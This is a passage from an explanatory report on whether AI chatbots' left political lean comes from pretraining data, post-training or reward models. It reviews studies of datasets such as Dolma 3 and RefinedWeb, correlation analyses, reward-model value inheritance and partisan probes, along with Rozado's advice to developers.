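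The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude appears in every version of the test, so developers' choices probably matter. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, also says in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) that the decisions companies make while building chatbots can shape the chatbots' values. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training stage, because the companies use different pretraining data as well as different examples, raters and instructions, and the Post tested only the finished products.

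### Rozado's advice to developers

Rozado wants chatbots to be accurate about facts and to avoid taking sides on lawful questions of value that divide people along party lines. For example, he said in 2023 that a chatbot may state that vaccines do not cause autism but should not take a position on abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty. He is closer to Hagendorff on honesty than their conclusions suggest, and they disagree mainly about whether a model should have opinions about values.

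In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, he adds that developers should tell users about their models' measured leanings and invest in interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. He also wants independent organisations to monitor political bias and governments to consider impartiality when they buy AI systems.

Rozado does not tell developers which training data to change, and he could hardly do so without knowing where the lean comes from. His experiments are still useful to them, because fine-tuning could reduce a lean even if pretraining had caused it. Monitoring may be harder than he suggests, because the results can depend on the instructions given to the model. An organisation that used the Post's instructions would report that GPT-5.5 was one-sided four times out of five, compared with about one time in three for an organisation that gave it no special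 instructions.

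## Does the lean come from the pretraining data after all?

The pretraining data can explain a chatbot's left lean only if it contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text and the base model picks up the imbalance. Researchers now have good evidence of the imbalance. They also have some evidence that base models pick it up, but most of that evidence is correlational.

### Wikipedia, news and the rest of the web

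Rozado was looking into this possibility while still revising his base-model study. In June 2024 he published *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, for which he collected 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of public figures, and used gpt-3.5-turbo to judge the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mentioned them. The passages were somewhat more negative about people on the right, including American presidents, senators and journalists, but he found no such difference for British MPs or American think tanks.

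He then looked for the same associations in OpenAI's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words according to the contexts they appear in. The two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated. Rozado concluded that Wikipedia probably influences language models, though he allowed that some third factor might influence both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, since Wikipedia's editors rely on it and developers train models on it. He also found it paradoxical that base models showed no strong preferences on political tests.

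By 2025 Rozado was less sure that Wikipedia could matter so much. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, he doubted that even Wikipedia, news articles and academic papers together make up enough of the data to explain the lean, since blogs and social media also take up a large share. He pointed out that it would be more useful to know each source's share of the *political* text. For example, if 5% of documents are political, news sites that supply 2% of all documents could supply up to two-fifths of the political ones.

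Meta was much more confident in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its announcement of the new models. It wrote that leading models have historically leaned left "due to the types of training data available on the internet", but gave no evidence. Meta did report that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 on a set of contentious topics. However, it had more than doubled the pretraining data since Llama 3 and also redesigned its post-training, so either change could have caused the drop.

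Outsiders cannot check Meta's explanation against the data. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford centre that studies large AI models, gave the company zero for disclosing its main public datasets. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports that experts consider the reality more complex, though it also attributes much of the bias to training data. Meta may well be right, but it has an obvious reason to blame the internet rather than its own choices.

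### The political mix of open datasets

Some developers publish their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron and colleagues examined six of these datasets. Four were used to pretrain OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and two were used to post-train OLMo 3. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and used two language models to label every document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

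| Dataset | Stage | Political documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3 SFT | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
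| DPO mix | OLMo 3 DPO | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The overall average of about three to one is a little misleading, because the pretraining datasets average about two to one and the two post-training datasets are much more lopsided.

The labels contain errors, but probably not enough to overturn the result. When the researchers tested their method on news articles, it identified 75% of the right-leaning ones and only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Mislabelling neutral documents would be a bigger problem, because there are so many of them. If the method wrongly labelled just 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the left-leaning total. However, the researchers also counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pretraining datasets, without using the labels,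 and again found more from the left.

This partly answers Rozado's doubt about sources. RefinedWeb, which is text from across the web, contains more than twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, so the lean need not come from Wikipedia or universities in particular. The left-leaning documents are more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones are more often about taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

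Ceron and colleagues compared stances in the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as the welfare state, migration, and law and order. They used another language model to count the documents that supported or opposed each position. To measure the models' stances, they took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, where voters compare their views with those of parties. They gave a model 72 versions of each statement, 30 times each, which produced 2,160 answers per statement.

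OLMo 3's base model, which had no post-training, took the same sides as its post-trained versions. For example, it favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed tighter limits on migration. Its stances were weaker and fell short of statistical significance on two of the eight issues. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training created the lean from nothing.

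The training data fits well with the idea that fine-tuning amplifies a lean already present in pretraining. In Dolma 3, about 64% of the political documents lean left, compared with 86% in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. A model that reproduced the political mix it had seen most recently would lean slightly left after pretraining and strongly left after SFT. The SFT data also took significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, always in the same direction. Developers often have other chat models write their SFT examples, which may be one reason the examples are so lopsided.

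The DPO figure is harder to interpret because a count of documents cannot show whether the training rewarded left-leaning answers. A preference dataset could contain many such answers that were rejected as often as they were preferred.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

The correlation of 0.92 comes from only eight data points, one for each issue, so it is weaker evidence that OLMo 3 got its political lean from Dolma 3 than its size suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. After SFT the correlation is 0.96, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.99, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

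A correlation also doesn't measure how strong a lean is. If every stance of a base model were a tenth as strong, the correlation with its training data would be the same. The figures therefore can't show whether a base model has a faint lean that post-training amplifies or a strong lean hidden by muddled answers.

A match between a model's answers and its training data also doesn't show which text the model learned from. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not causal, and that they could follow the lean from stage to stage in only one model family. They leave it to future work to test causation by changing the data and seeing whether the model's answers change.

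Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) had more data points in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* They asked eight models whether they agreed with the rulings in 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. They then searched the training data for documents about the same issues and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the ruling. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, the original OLMo's training dataset.

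The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated fairly well with Dolma (0.57 and 0.63), but not significantly with American public opinion in a survey on the same cases. But GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with Dolma, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained GPT-4o on. Large collections of English web text are probably similar enough that the answers of a model trained on one will correlate with the others.

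All eight models had been through post-training, so the study cannot show what their base models would have answered. Xu and colleagues looked for a correlation with the post-training data and found no significant one. This is some evidence that the pattern came from pretraining, since post-training evidently had not erased it. Post-training may still have strengthened the models' views without changing which rulings they favoured.

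At least one base model also lacks the preference its data might suggest. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen 2.5's pretraining data as mainly Chinese, yet its base version did not favour China. Text in Chinese does not necessarily favour China, though, and the researchers did not measure how much of it did.

### Reward models carry values from pretraining

Pretraining can influence a chat model a second time during RLHF, because the reward model, which predicts the raters' choices, is built from a pretrained language model. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

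Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at the score each model gave every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". They found the same difference between the original Llama and Gemma models, including versions that had only been through pretraining.

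They also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same judgements. With about 77,000 judgements, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 or more to largely remove it. With a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. So the judgements changed the reward models' values, but the starting model still mattered.

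The same thing could happen with politics. Suppose a base model has picked up a slight preference for left-leaning answers about immigration, and a company turns it into a reward model. The company's raters are evenly divided on immigration, so their judgements do little to change that preference. The reward model gives left-leaning answers slightly higher scores, and training on those scores moves the chat model left. A researcher who compared the chat model with its base would correctly conclude that the shift happened in post-training. But the preference that caused it came from the reward model's pretraining, and the reward model may have been built from a different base model than the chat model was.

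Christian and colleagues did not test for this. Their main contrast, between achievement and relationships, does not correspond to right and left. They also measured five moral values, and the results were politically mixed. Llama-based reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. They note that an earlier study by Fulay and colleagues found political bias in reward models but did not determine its source. DPO avoids this route because it has no separate reward model, though an AI rater could bring in values from its own pretraining in a similar way.

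### Which preferences survive post-training?

The case for pretraining would be stronger if post-training mostly left a base model's preferences alone. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence of this than it first appears, because it uses "bias" in an unusual sense, to mean that a model keeps giving one answer when many would do. For example, when OLMo 3 was asked to choose a random popular butterfly, it picked the monarch every time after SFT.

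The researchers called such a habit deep if it persisted when they asked the question in a different setting. The model still answered with the monarch in 93% of these reworded questions, including one about which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. Its most common random number, 42, fell from 73% of answers to 13%, so they classed that habit as shallow.

They put 4,442 questions of this kind to OLMo 3 at each stage of training. Deep habits appeared on 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% after post-training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After SFT, the deepest habits matched the base model's top answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the shallowest.

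Vo and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes questions, so their results don't measure political lean. Preferences like the one for monarch butterflies may also be a poor guide to political ones. Faulborn and colleagues found that political leanings were stable in chat models and unstable in base models, almost the reverse of what we would expect if the stable leanings came from pretraining.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a better experiment, though it too isn't about politics. The researchers studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, by fine-tuning different base models on each other's instruction data. The models overwhelmingly kept the biases of their own pretraining. Because the researchers changed the fine-tuning data while keeping the base model the same, this is much stronger evidence about cause than a correlation. Repeating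 the experiment with political questions, by swapping the fine-tuning data of two base models with different leans, would show whether the lean followed the base model or the data.

### Partisan voices behind a centrist average

A base model that scores near the centre may still write highly partisan text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, some of them political. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster for the American people. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

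So it is misleading to call such a base model neutral. It seems to have learned to imitate partisans of both sides, and the opening of a sentence helps determine which. Any overall lean would depend on how often it imitates each side. Of the four examples Tam prints about contested policies and Donald Trump's presidency, three leaned left and one leaned right, but four examples are far too few to estimate those frequencies.

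Tam also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe uses the numbers inside the chat model as it processes a tweet to tell Democratic from Republican text. Its AUC was 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The chat model therefore still contains information about partisanship even though it writes balanced text.

When Tam applied the probe to the 84 openings, the base model's scores spanned a range more than four times as wide as the chat model's. She interprets this to mean that post-training compressed the partisan signal without removing it. But she trained the probe only on the chat model. Post-training may have changed how the model represents partisanship internally, so a high score from the base model may not mean that the text is Republican. Tam acknowledges this problem, and settling it would require a second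 probe trained on the base model. The difference between the texts the two models wrote does not depend on the probe.

Recognizing partisan text is also different from favouring a party. A political reporter can tell a Democratic speech from a Republican one without preferring either, and a language model must be able to tell them apart to predict how each will continue. The probe is good evidence that political knowledge survives post-training, but it cannot show that a left lean survives too.

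Tam suggests that the left lean other researchers have found may be a product of forced-choice tests, which don't let a model say that there are arguments on both sides. That may explain some of the results, but Rozado also found a left lean when he let chat models write freely. Tam's conclusion is based on a single small model.
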